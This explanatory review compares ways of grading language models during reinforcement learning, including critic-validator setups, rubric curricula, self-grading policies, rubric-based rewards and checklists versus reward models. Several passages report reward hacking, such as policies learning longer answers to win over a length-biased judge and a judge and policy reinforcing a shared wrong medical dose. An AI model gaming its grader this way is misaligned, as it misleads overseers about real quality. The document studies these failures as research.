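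RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on a set of programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6. AceCoder-Rule, which runs a fixed set of tests, reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, over 97% fewer than AceCoder-Rule's 7.86 million, though as Wu and colleagues point out, tests take little compute to run. The harder problem is that nobody can list every input on which a program might fail. Training the critic helped only slightly here too. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the score was 93.3% with a trained critic and 92.1% with a frozen one, a difference of two problems.

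### What could validate a point about a poem?

Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories, but they tested it only on facts and programs. A critic can object that the third line of a poem is flat, but nobody can check that in an encyclopaedia. The validator would have to be another LLM judge, and the critic would then learn to find faults that this judge accepts. The critic could instead be limited to what a program can check, such as the number of lines or the rhyme scheme, and the generator would then learn to write poems that are correct in form.

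Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case of an unreliable validator by replacing its verdicts with random ones. The share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. An LLM judge would be more accurate than random verdicts, but its mistakes would also be more systematic, so both models could exploit them.

Even with a good validator, the minimum may be the wrong way to grade a poem, because a reader can love a poem with a weak third line. RLAC suits the parts of an open-ended response where a single fault matters, such as the factual claims in a biography or the dose in a medical explanation, but another method has to judge the rest.

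### A fixed judge with changing criteria

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the verifier fixed and changes what it judges. The verifier is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it and the policy begin as the same model, but only the policy learns. The method, RcRL, uses no human labels and no stronger model during training, although people wrote the rubric, which has 13 criteria for stories.

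Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. The program adds another every 100 steps, moving through plot and character to originality. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps after training models on single criteria. The models kept improving on their own criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

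For each criterion, the judge compares every pair among the eight stories written for a prompt. A story's reward on that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Suppose the third criterion, character depth, has just been added, and a story wins six comparisons on it, three on following the prompt and five on plot. Its reward is

½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 5/7 = 0.71

The judge compares stories instead of scoring each one on an absolute scale, so it can't give every story full marks. But it has to pick winners even when the stories are equally good. If it chose at random, the win rates on a criterion would still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the policy would learn from that noise. Each prompt also needs at least 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are active.

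### Did the curriculum improve the stories?

On FictionBench, a test of short fiction, GPT-5.2 preferred the stories of Qwen3-4B trained with RcRL to those of the untrained model 73.9% of the time. This figure comes from 280 judgements, seven for each of 40 pairs of stories written for 20 prompts. Repeated judgements reduce the judge's random variation but add no new stories. If the 40 pairs are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A separate average over five training runs was about 75%, so there is little doubt about the improvement over the untrained model.

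It is less clear which part of the method is responsible. The table shows win rates against the untrained model on FictionBench.

| | All criteria at once | Criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| One score per story | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain. The curriculum added about 4 points with pairwise rewards and nothing without them, and both differences are well within the margin of error. Three random orders of the criteria gave 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the planned order was no better than a random one. The evidence for the curriculum is stronger on another benchmark, Creative Writing v3. The two pairwise versions had similar win rates there against the untrained model, but RcRL's Elo rating, which also reflects comparisons with other models, was much higher (1,577 to 1,195).

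Motwani and colleagues also had three professional annotators compare stories from the trained and untrained models. Each judged 500 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and on average they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction using its own judgements. The annotators didn't compare RcRL with the version with pairwise rewards but no curriculum, so we don't know whether readers would notice what the curriculum adds.

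On HealthBench, RcRL improved Qwen3-4B's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training with all criteria at once and a single score per response. Most of the gain came from the curriculum, since adding criteria one by one without pairwise comparisons already gave 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists side effects, are easier to score in isolation than the plot of a story. They drew the 13 health criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the training targeted what the benchmark measures.

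### What if judging isn't easier than writing?

RcRL depends on the model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one. Motwani and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. To measure it, they had a model write several stories for a prompt and pick the one it judged best through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single attempt more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

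For two responses, the expected gain in quality from letting the judge choose is

gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's responses, and ν is the judge's accuracy at picking the better one, minus one half, with larger differences counting for more. Suppose two stories have qualities of 0.7 and 0.5, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time. The expected quality of its choice is 0.64, compared with 0.60 for a random choice, so the gap is 0.04, which equals μ × ν = 0.2 × 0.2. Motwani and colleagues prove that, for a small and idealised training step, the policy improves in proportion to this gap.

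If all the stories are equally good, μ is 0. If the judge picks the better story only as often as chance, ν is 0. If the judge picks the worse story more often, ν is negative and training makes the policy worse. In the example, 40% accuracy would make the gap −0.02.

The proof requires a positive gap at every step, but the published measurement uses stories from untrained models. As training changes the policy, the frozen judge compares stories unlike those used to measure its skill. Adding criteria may slow the decline in its skill, but can't give it abilities it lacked at the start. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with RcRL had a win rate of only 54.6%, compared with 75.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model, as we would expect if small models are poor judges of their own stories.

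For some tasks, judging takes the same knowledge as writing. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-GRM graded badly because it couldn't assess real-time data. If a user asks for today's exchange rate, a model without access to the current rate can't reliably give it or check it. Similarly, a model that has wrongly learned that Einstein was born in New York will write this in a biography and then approve it, unless something like RLAC's validator looks it up.

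### Developers whose models grade themselves

DeepSeek has used its own models as graders since at least 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged responses to open-ended questions by voting, and its verdicts became feedback for its own training. On RewardBench, which measures a judge's accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0, about the same as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.6 with six votes. Voting raised the reasoning score from 84.3 to 89.2 but left the score on ordinary chat at 96.9, so these results are little evidence that voting helps with open-ended conversation.

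*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and uses the policy itself as the grader. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced preference-based reward models with prompts accompanied by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the policy both to respond and to grade. DeepSeek says the model's reasoning ability carries over to its judgements, so a small and varied set of human annotations is enough. This is plausible, since a policy that learns more about medicine should also get better at spotting medical mistakes.

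The description calls the scoring highly robust but gives no accuracy for the judge, no number of annotations and no comparison with a separate grader. It also doesn't state how the model is rewarded for judging, so the judge may be trained to match human labels or, as in SERL, only to be consistent with itself. The description shows that a leading developer considers joint training practical at scale, but not how well the judge works.

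A model can also grade itself without writing a verdict, by using its own confidence in an answer as the reward. VeriFree and RLPR use the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) points out that researchers had tested such methods only on short answers or on tasks that a program could check, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods work on essays.

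### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question about a medicine, and six of them give an outdated dose. A judge that started as the same model is likely to accept the outdated dose. If it gives those six a reward of 1 and the two correct answers 0, GRPO assigns advantages of about +0.58 to the wrong answers and −1.73 to the correct ones. Training then removes the correct dose from the policy's answers, and the average reward rises because the judge and the policy agree more often.

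A frozen verifier keeps making the same mistakes. Training it alongside the model it grades can change those mistakes but doesn't guarantee to reduce them. If the two share parameters, an update to one can also change the other, so a correction from a human label may improve both, but errors may also spread between them.

Shared mistakes occur even when answers are checkable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes tasks on which every attempt failed because the verifier was wrong. The most common cause was that the reference solution and the verifier had derived the answer in the same way and contained the same mistake, so the reference passed and every correct answer was rejected. The developers now trust such a result only after an independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem.

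RLAC's programming experiments had a similar weakness. The training problems came without reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues generated them with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was also one of the policies they trained. If a reference solution and the policy's solution contained the same mistake, the critic's tests would not detect it. They therefore repeated the training with solutions from GPT-4o, and the average score barely changed, from 56.6 to 56.5. Shared mistakes evidently made little difference here, perhaps because the reference solutions also had to pass the dataset's original tests.

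A second model is a weaker safeguard for essays and advice, where no such tests exist. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that even their panel of judges from different companies may fail in the same ways as the verifiers it checks. Developers can still check an essay's factual claims with an outside source, as in RLAC. To check its style or argument, they would have to show people the responses on which the policy and its grader agree most confidently, because a preference shared by the two would never show up as a disagreement.

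## How does a rubric-based grader work?

A rubric-based grader answers several narrow questions about a response instead of one broad question about whether it is good, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark essays against written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several aspects of a response separately, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Developers use both kinds in training.

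### From criteria to a reward

The judge decides whether each of the rubric's weighted criteria holds for the response. Positive weights mark qualities the response should have, while negative weights mark faults it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

R = (P + N) / T

Here P is the total weight of the positive criteria that the response meets, N is the total weight of the negative criteria it avoids (ignoring the minus signs), and T is the total weight of all the criteria, again ignoring the signs.

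Suppose the rubric for the question about sudden chest pain has a weight of 5 for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining what to do while waiting, and −2 for presenting a guess as a diagnosis. T is then 10.

| Response | Ambulance (5) | What to do while waiting (3) | Guess as diagnosis (−2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | (5 + 0) / 10 = 0.5 |
| B | yes | no | no | (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 |
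| C | no | yes | no | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |
| D (blank) | no | no | no | (0 + 2) / 10 = 0.2 |

The blank response earns 0.2 just for avoiding the fault. This makes no difference to GRPO, because R is the sum of the weights of all the criteria that hold (3, 5, 3 and 0 for the four responses), shifted by one constant and then divided by another. GRPO's normalisation removes both constants, so R and the sum give the same advantages, about +0.14, +1.26, +0.14 and −1.54.

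The tie between A and C matters more. C never mentions an ambulance, but it makes up for this by giving advice about waiting and not guessing. Any weighted sum can let points from some criteria offset a missed one. To prevent that here, the ambulance criterion would need a weight above 5, the total of the other two. Developers can also add an override. In *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trains AI agents to use software tools safely, an agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that whole part of the rubric. A judge model decides only whether the agent refused a request. Programs check every other type of criterion, based on which tools the agent used and what it entered.

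For essays and advice, a judge usually has to make all the decisions, some of them difficult. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. The judges' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria, ranged from 56% to 85%. Guessing would give 50%.

The weights are also hard to choose, and people may find it easier to compare responses than to assign numbers. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a way to infer the weights from such comparisons. If a doctor prefers A to C, for example, the weight on the ambulance criterion must exceed the other two combined. Each further choice narrows the range of possible weights. Sometimes no weights fit all of one person's choices, so a weighted sum can't describe how that person judges.

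### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the founding demonstration that prompt-specific rubrics can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. They worked at Scale AI, which produces training data, and built two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones.

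The rubric writer gets the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). For example, one medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the calculated full dose is 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended initial dose is only about 150. The rubric therefore has one essential criterion for using the right formula, another for recommending about 150, and a less important one for explaining why a partial dose is safer.

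Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge uses the whole rubric to give the response a single score from 1 to 10.

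The implicit version did better overall. It beat a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so the HealthBench gain could partly reflect a policy that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key.

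The implicit version loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive. Its judge outputs only the final score, so a reader can't tell which criteria a response failed or how much each failure lowered the score. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and leave the choice to developers.

### How much does the reference answer contribute?

To separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric-trained policies in this table used the implicit version.

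| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped the judge about as much as a rubric written without one. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The best result came from having a model convert the reference answer into rubric criteria.

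The physicians' rubrics did slightly worse than those, even though HealthBench also scores its final tests with physicians' rubrics. The 1.1-point gap may be noise, because rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9% here and 37.2% in another comparison on the same benchmark.

The choice of rubric writer also had a modest effect. Rubrics that six models wrote without reference answers led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Those from Qwen-7B, the smallest model, led to 31.9%, close to the 32.4% from o3-mini's. Giving o3-mini the reference answers added 3.5 points, more than the range between the six writers, so much of the expertise in the rubrics evidently came from the answers.

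These results therefore apply more to tasks that are hard to check than to open-ended ones. The rubric can break the answer to the bicarbonate question into parts, but there is no single reference answer on which to base a rubric for a letter of condolence.

When a reference answer lacks detail, the rubric writer fills the gaps. In one published science example, the question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol. The writer turned it into seven criteria, including one for explaining how "immulcifiers" work. If the judge applied that criterion literally, a response that pointed out the mistaken word could score lower than one that treated it as a real term.

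### Which criteria matter?

Gunjal and colleagues then removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, so the less important ones seem to help. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance from the judge's instructions raised the score to 38.8%. That increase may be noise too, but it gives no evidence that weighting the criteria helps.

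Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Another possible reason is confusing wording. They say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one means avoiding the mistake. But they asked the rubric writer for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention", and the bicarbonate rubric includes one about failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too quickly. If that pitfall had a positive weight, a judge that took it literally would reward the omission.

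Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the rubric for each prompt with four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. The generic criteria did worse, and the researchers attribute this to the criteria missing what each question required. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that rubrics people wrote for a specific question identified the better response more accurately than more general rubrics.

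Using a rubric raised the policy's score most when the training judge was the smallest model, Qwen-7B. This may be because a rubric tells weak judges what to look for, but the gains didn't shrink steadily as judges got larger. With Qwen-7B, the score rose 4.7 points, from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with Qwen-14B, 0.8 with Qwen-32B and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

### Where rubrics come from now

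Experts still write some rubrics by hand. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. At that rate, a training set of 100,000 prompts would need nearly a million criteria. Writing a single rubric for a whole type of task takes less effort, and Motwani and colleagues did this for stories. RubricRAG instead retrieves rubrics that experts wrote for other questions and uses them to help a model write a new one.

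In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard collect expert judgements before writing the criteria. Their policy rewrites users' questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades. The developers turn these explanations into four weighted criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's meaning, keeps important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. Before training, they check that a judge using the criteria ranks rewrites as the experts did.

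The rubric also helps GRPO by producing different rewards within a group. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of success and the reward is either 1 or 0, all eight rewrites in a group will fail 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from them. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, 6.5% of groups had differing rewards under the 1-or-0 scheme, compared with 44% when they combined the rubric with a graded score for the search results. Search performance improved by up to 6.7%.

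However, the test used Natural Questions, a collection of general factual questions. A program computed the search score by looking for stored answers in the retrieved passages. The experiment therefore shows that a more detailed reward can help when an answer key exists, but it doesn't test the financial questions that motivated the method.

*RubricHub* (2026) automates rubric writing on a much larger scale, moving from coarse criteria to fine ones. The dataset contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics. Medicine and science make up 27.1% each, instruction following 20.9%, writing 15.9%, and general chat the rest. Writing and medical prompts have more than 30 criteria each on average, compared with 7.5 in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A judge that considered 30 criteria separately for each of 16 responses would make 480 decisions per prompt.

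A rubric can have many criteria and still be unbalanced. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from RubricHub, and all the weights in their data were positive. A policy could lose reward by leaving something out, but adding something false or irrelevant reduced its reward only if it lowered the score on those positive criteria.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric, like a fixed verifier, can miss behavior that the policy learns during training. If a policy learns to open every answer with praise for the question, a rubric written before training is unlikely to mention it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) addresses this by adding criteria during training. A separate model, o3-mini, makes eight pairwise comparisons of responses and extracts new criteria from the differences. The new criteria then help determine the reward.

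On test prompts with fixed rubrics, policies trained this way outperformed those trained with people's original rubrics or with a single score from a judge. If the test rubrics could change, the method could appear to improve the policy just by changing the standard.

Results on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, are less encouraging. Figures compiled in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show that the method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate from 33.5% to 55.0%. But with a correction for the judge's preference for long responses, the win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. The policy had apparently learned to write longer answers. The new criteria didn't prevent this and may have encouraged it, since a model comparing two responses can easily turn "this one also covers X" into a new criterion.

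DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, also uses rubrics that change during training, but bases them on evidence found by searching. This suits questions about recent events, where a rubric written from memory could require outdated facts.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge

The methods described so far use existing models to write and apply the rubrics. In Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues instead train both the rubric writer and the judge with reinforcement learning. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge is then given the prompt, the rubric and two responses, comments on each criterion, and picks the better response.

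The rubric writer and the judge both start as Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements. GRPO then trains them in turns on response pairs from OpenRubrics, a preference dataset, with a different part of the data for each round. While the judge trains, the rubrics stay fixed, and the judge gets a reward of 1 for choosing the response labelled as better, plus a reward for addressing every criterion in the required format. While the writer trains, the judge stays fixed, and the writer gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to choose the response labelled as better, and 0 otherwise.

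In one example, a user mentions armed conflict but asks whether a thumb war is violent, either physically or psychologically. The first response discusses armed conflict and the second discusses the game. The rubric from the trained rubric writer makes addressing thumb wars a hard rule, so the judge picks the second response, while JudgeLRM picked the first.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on ten sets of response pairs, five of which test whether a judge notices when a response breaks instructions. Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 when prompted to write and apply rubrics without Rubric-ARM's training, and Rubric-RM, a similar pair of models trained only by imitation, averaged 70.1. Reinforcement learning therefore added at most 4.7 points. Rubric-ARM's lead over Rubric-RM was smaller (63.2 to 60.3) on WritingPreferenceBench, which covers creative and other writing that none of the compared judges had trained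 on.

Training the writer before the judge lowered the average across the ten sets to 72.4, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6. Xu and colleagues argue that a weak judge gives the writer a noisy reward. But one set on precise instructions accounts for more than 70% of each drop, so there is little evidence of a general benefit.

Rubric-ARM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on instruction-following and chat tests from 46.8 to 55.4 when used as the reward for GRPO. For creative writing, Xu and colleagues instead trained the policy with direct preference optimisation on Rubric-ARM's labels. It scored 39.3, barely above the 38.8 they list for Rubrics as Rewards.

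Rubric-ARM brings back preference labels, which determine the rewards of both the rubric writer and the judge. Xu and colleagues call these labels "ground truth". A rubric earns its reward by predicting the label, even if its criteria don't describe what makes a response good. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a criterion that requires thorough background will often earn a reward of 1.

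The writer also learns most from pairs where the choice of criteria changes the verdict. If one response is better in every way, any sensible rubric will lead the judge to choose it, so all the rubrics get a reward of 1 and the writer learns nothing from GRPO. If one story is more original and the other is better constructed, a rubric that emphasizes originality can get 1 while one that emphasizes construction gets 0, so the writer learns to prefer the criteria that match the annotator's taste.

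### Criteria drawn from the two responses

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves the judge's instructions instead of training the judge. The judge first reads both responses and lists how they differ. It then writes weighted criteria about those differences, guided by a meta-rubric. This is a general text that explains how to choose criteria and which faults to treat as unacceptable. For each criterion, the judge scores the first response against the second from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average.

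Suppose the judge compares two letters of condolence and gives personal detail a weight of 5 and clear prose a weight of 3. The first letter is slightly more personal (+1) but much clumsier (−2), so it scores (5 × 1 − 3 × 2) / 8 = −0.125 and loses. With a weight of 7 for personal detail, it would have scored +0.1 and won. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the judge chose the weights after reading both letters, so it could have picked a winner on overall impression and then set the weights to justify that choice.

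Seeing the responses seems to help the judge choose criteria. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-235B as the judge on RewardBench 2 and on the Chinese part of PPE's human preferences.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No explicit list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Original meta-rubric, before refinement | 85.4 | 74.6 |

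The full system averaged 89.4 across four benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best preference-based reward model tested, though that model has only 8 billion parameters. Jia and colleagues also marked what they considered obvious label errors in the PPE data after consulting several LLM judges and human reviewers. This may be reasonable, but consulting LLM judges could favour a system built on an LLM judge.

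In reinforcement learning, the judge compares one randomly chosen response from each group with the policy's other responses in that group. A group of eight therefore takes seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But the judge writes new criteria for each comparison, so it may score one letter mainly on warmth and another mainly on length. GRPO then compares those scores as if they measured the same thing.

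Replacing a preference-based reward model with the Open Rubric System raised the trained policy's average on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing, so the result is stronger evidence that the policy became a better judge than that it became a better writer.

Preference labels were used to develop the meta-rubric, but they are not used in individual comparisons. Experts wrote the original version, and a second model then proposed additions, deletions and changes. Jia and colleagues scored each candidate version by how often a judge using it agreed with people on about 2,000 labelled pairs, and kept the best. For particular subjects, people also studied the judge's errors on further preference data and approved changes to the text.

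The table gives a rough measure of what these labels contributed. The refined meta-rubric beat the experts' original by 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 7.7 on PPE, although the PPE gain also includes the effect of changes made for particular subjects. The labels are few compared with the 26 million preference pairs used to train a leading reward model, and their effect is visible in the edited rubric. But the judge is an ordinary instruction-tuned model whose original training probably included preference data, and nobody can identify that data's influence by reading the rubric.

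## Which kind of grader does better in direct comparisons?

No kind of grader does best in every comparison. In the comparison closest to a controlled test, training with a rubric produced the better policy for instructions with explicit requirements, while training with a preference-based reward model produced the better one for general chat. The result also depends on whether researchers measure the grader's accuracy or the quality of the policy it trains, because a grader that more accurately predicts which response people will choose can still train a worse policy.

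### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They turned 130,000 user requests from WildChat into checklists, which are rubrics of yes-or-no questions. Four small models first answered each request. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the answers, listed the ways a response could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. Every checklist also included a fixed item on whether the response addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. In early experiments without this item, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response.

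The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote two responses to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model marked each response on every item from 0 to 100, repeating this 25 times for a stable average. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contained a certain word, the program's result counted for half of that item's mark. The response with the higher weighted average was treated as the better one. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation.

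They then repeated the procedure with other graders choosing the better response. Two were preference-based reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM. Another was the same 72-billion-parameter judge, which received nearly the same instructions but no checklist and scored each response 25 times.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
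| IFEval (rules a program can check) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench (detailed requirements) | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests, adjusted for style) | 42.8 | 48.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests, adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

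The study's title overstates these results. The checklist was the only grader that improved all five scores, and it came first on the three benchmarks of explicit requirements. But Skywork came first on both benchmarks of general requests, which are closer to open-ended tasks. The study therefore doesn't show that checklists "consistently" outperform scalar reward models (those that output a single number), though Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence of this in their survey of rubrics.

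The last column is better evidence for checklists. The same model judged the responses with and without a checklist, and scores were 3 to 8 points higher with the checklist on every benchmark. The programs explain only part of this gain, because the policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. How the model wrote the checklists also mattered. When it saw only the request, without sample answers, the FollowBench score was 72.8, and all four measures in the IFEval score fell below the untrained model's.

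Viswanathan and colleagues found that the checklist helped most on FollowBench's content constraints, such as a request to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. Training with the checklist raised this score from 60.0 to 66.4, while training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that training with checklists makes the policy attend to the whole instruction. This is plausible, but the score looks noisy, because it was only 55.2 when the checklist was used without the programs, which check format and can't judge content.

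One published pair of responses shows what a checklist can miss. The request was for a sentence containing the word "dense". One response described a forest whose trees blocked the sunlight, and the other described a forest floor under "a thick, lush layer of dense vegetation". The checklist asked whether the sentence contained the word and was coherent and grammatical, and the judge scored the two responses 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0. Viswanathan and colleagues consider Skywork too sensitive to wording, but an editor might well prefer the first response too, since "thick" and "dense" repeat each other in the second.

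### A policy that plans before it writes

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) makes a strong case for keeping preference-based reward models. In its method, Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT), the policy writes a plan and then a response, and the reward model scores only the response. The policy first imitates about 6,000 plans and responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. GRPO then trains it on about 7,500 WildChat prompts, with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

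Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 10.1 on three chat benchmarks before this training. Without plans, imitating Gemini's responses raised the average to 18.5, and GRPO then raised it to 35.8. With plans, the average was 19.4 after imitation and 44.0 after GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against the reward model, and planning added about 8 points. Planning hardly affected the creative-writing score, which was 84.3 with it and 83.6 without.

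Bhaskar and colleagues also compared their RLMT policy with the released checklist model. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across the three chat benchmarks and one creative-writing benchmark, the RLMT policy averaged 48.3 and the checklist model 32.1. However, the two projects used different training methods as well as different graders. Averaging the published scores for simpler versions of the reward-model policy shows how much the training methods matter.

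| Grader | Training method | Plans first? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No | 29.8 |
| Checklist | Direct preference optimisation | No | 32.1 |
| Reward model | Direct preference optimisation | No | 33.8 |
| Reward model | GRPO | No | 42.0 |
| Reward model | GRPO | Yes | 48.3 |

The reward model's 16.2-point lead is good evidence that GRPO and planning help, but not that either grader is better. With the same training algorithm and no planning, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points. Even this comparison isn't fair, because only the reward-model policy had been trained to imitate Gemini, and that training alone raised its creative-writing score from 49.8 to 65.4. On AlpacaEval, the checklist model was ahead by 40.2 to 31.4.

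Bhaskar and colleagues changed only the reward model, which gives better evidence about graders. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a policy that planned averaged 14.8 on chat when ArmoRM supplied the reward, 35.4 with Skywork and 39.0 with a newer Skywork model. Training with ArmoRM also lowered the creative-writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. These gaps are larger than any between checklists and reward models in the previous study. So if a rubric beats one reward model in an experiment, that may only mean the reward model was a poor choice.

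A strong reward model also has drawbacks. Bhaskar and colleagues write that it can preserve performance outside chat, but their policy scored 47.7 on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, with the newer Skywork model and 61.7 with the older one. RLMT also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's IFEval score from 75.6 to 57.1, with most of the drop during GRPO. They attribute this drop to the reward model, because a model trained on preferences has trouble telling whether a response obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas". Skywork and ArmoRM also lowered IFEval scores in the checklist study.

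### Which grader best predicts what people prefer?

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test whether graders share people's taste in writing when neither response contains an obvious mistake. Twenty language models wrote responses to creative prompts. An automatic filter removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair was kept only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

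| Grader | Models tested | Mean accuracy | Range across models and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| Prompted LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | about 65% | 50.3–81.8% |

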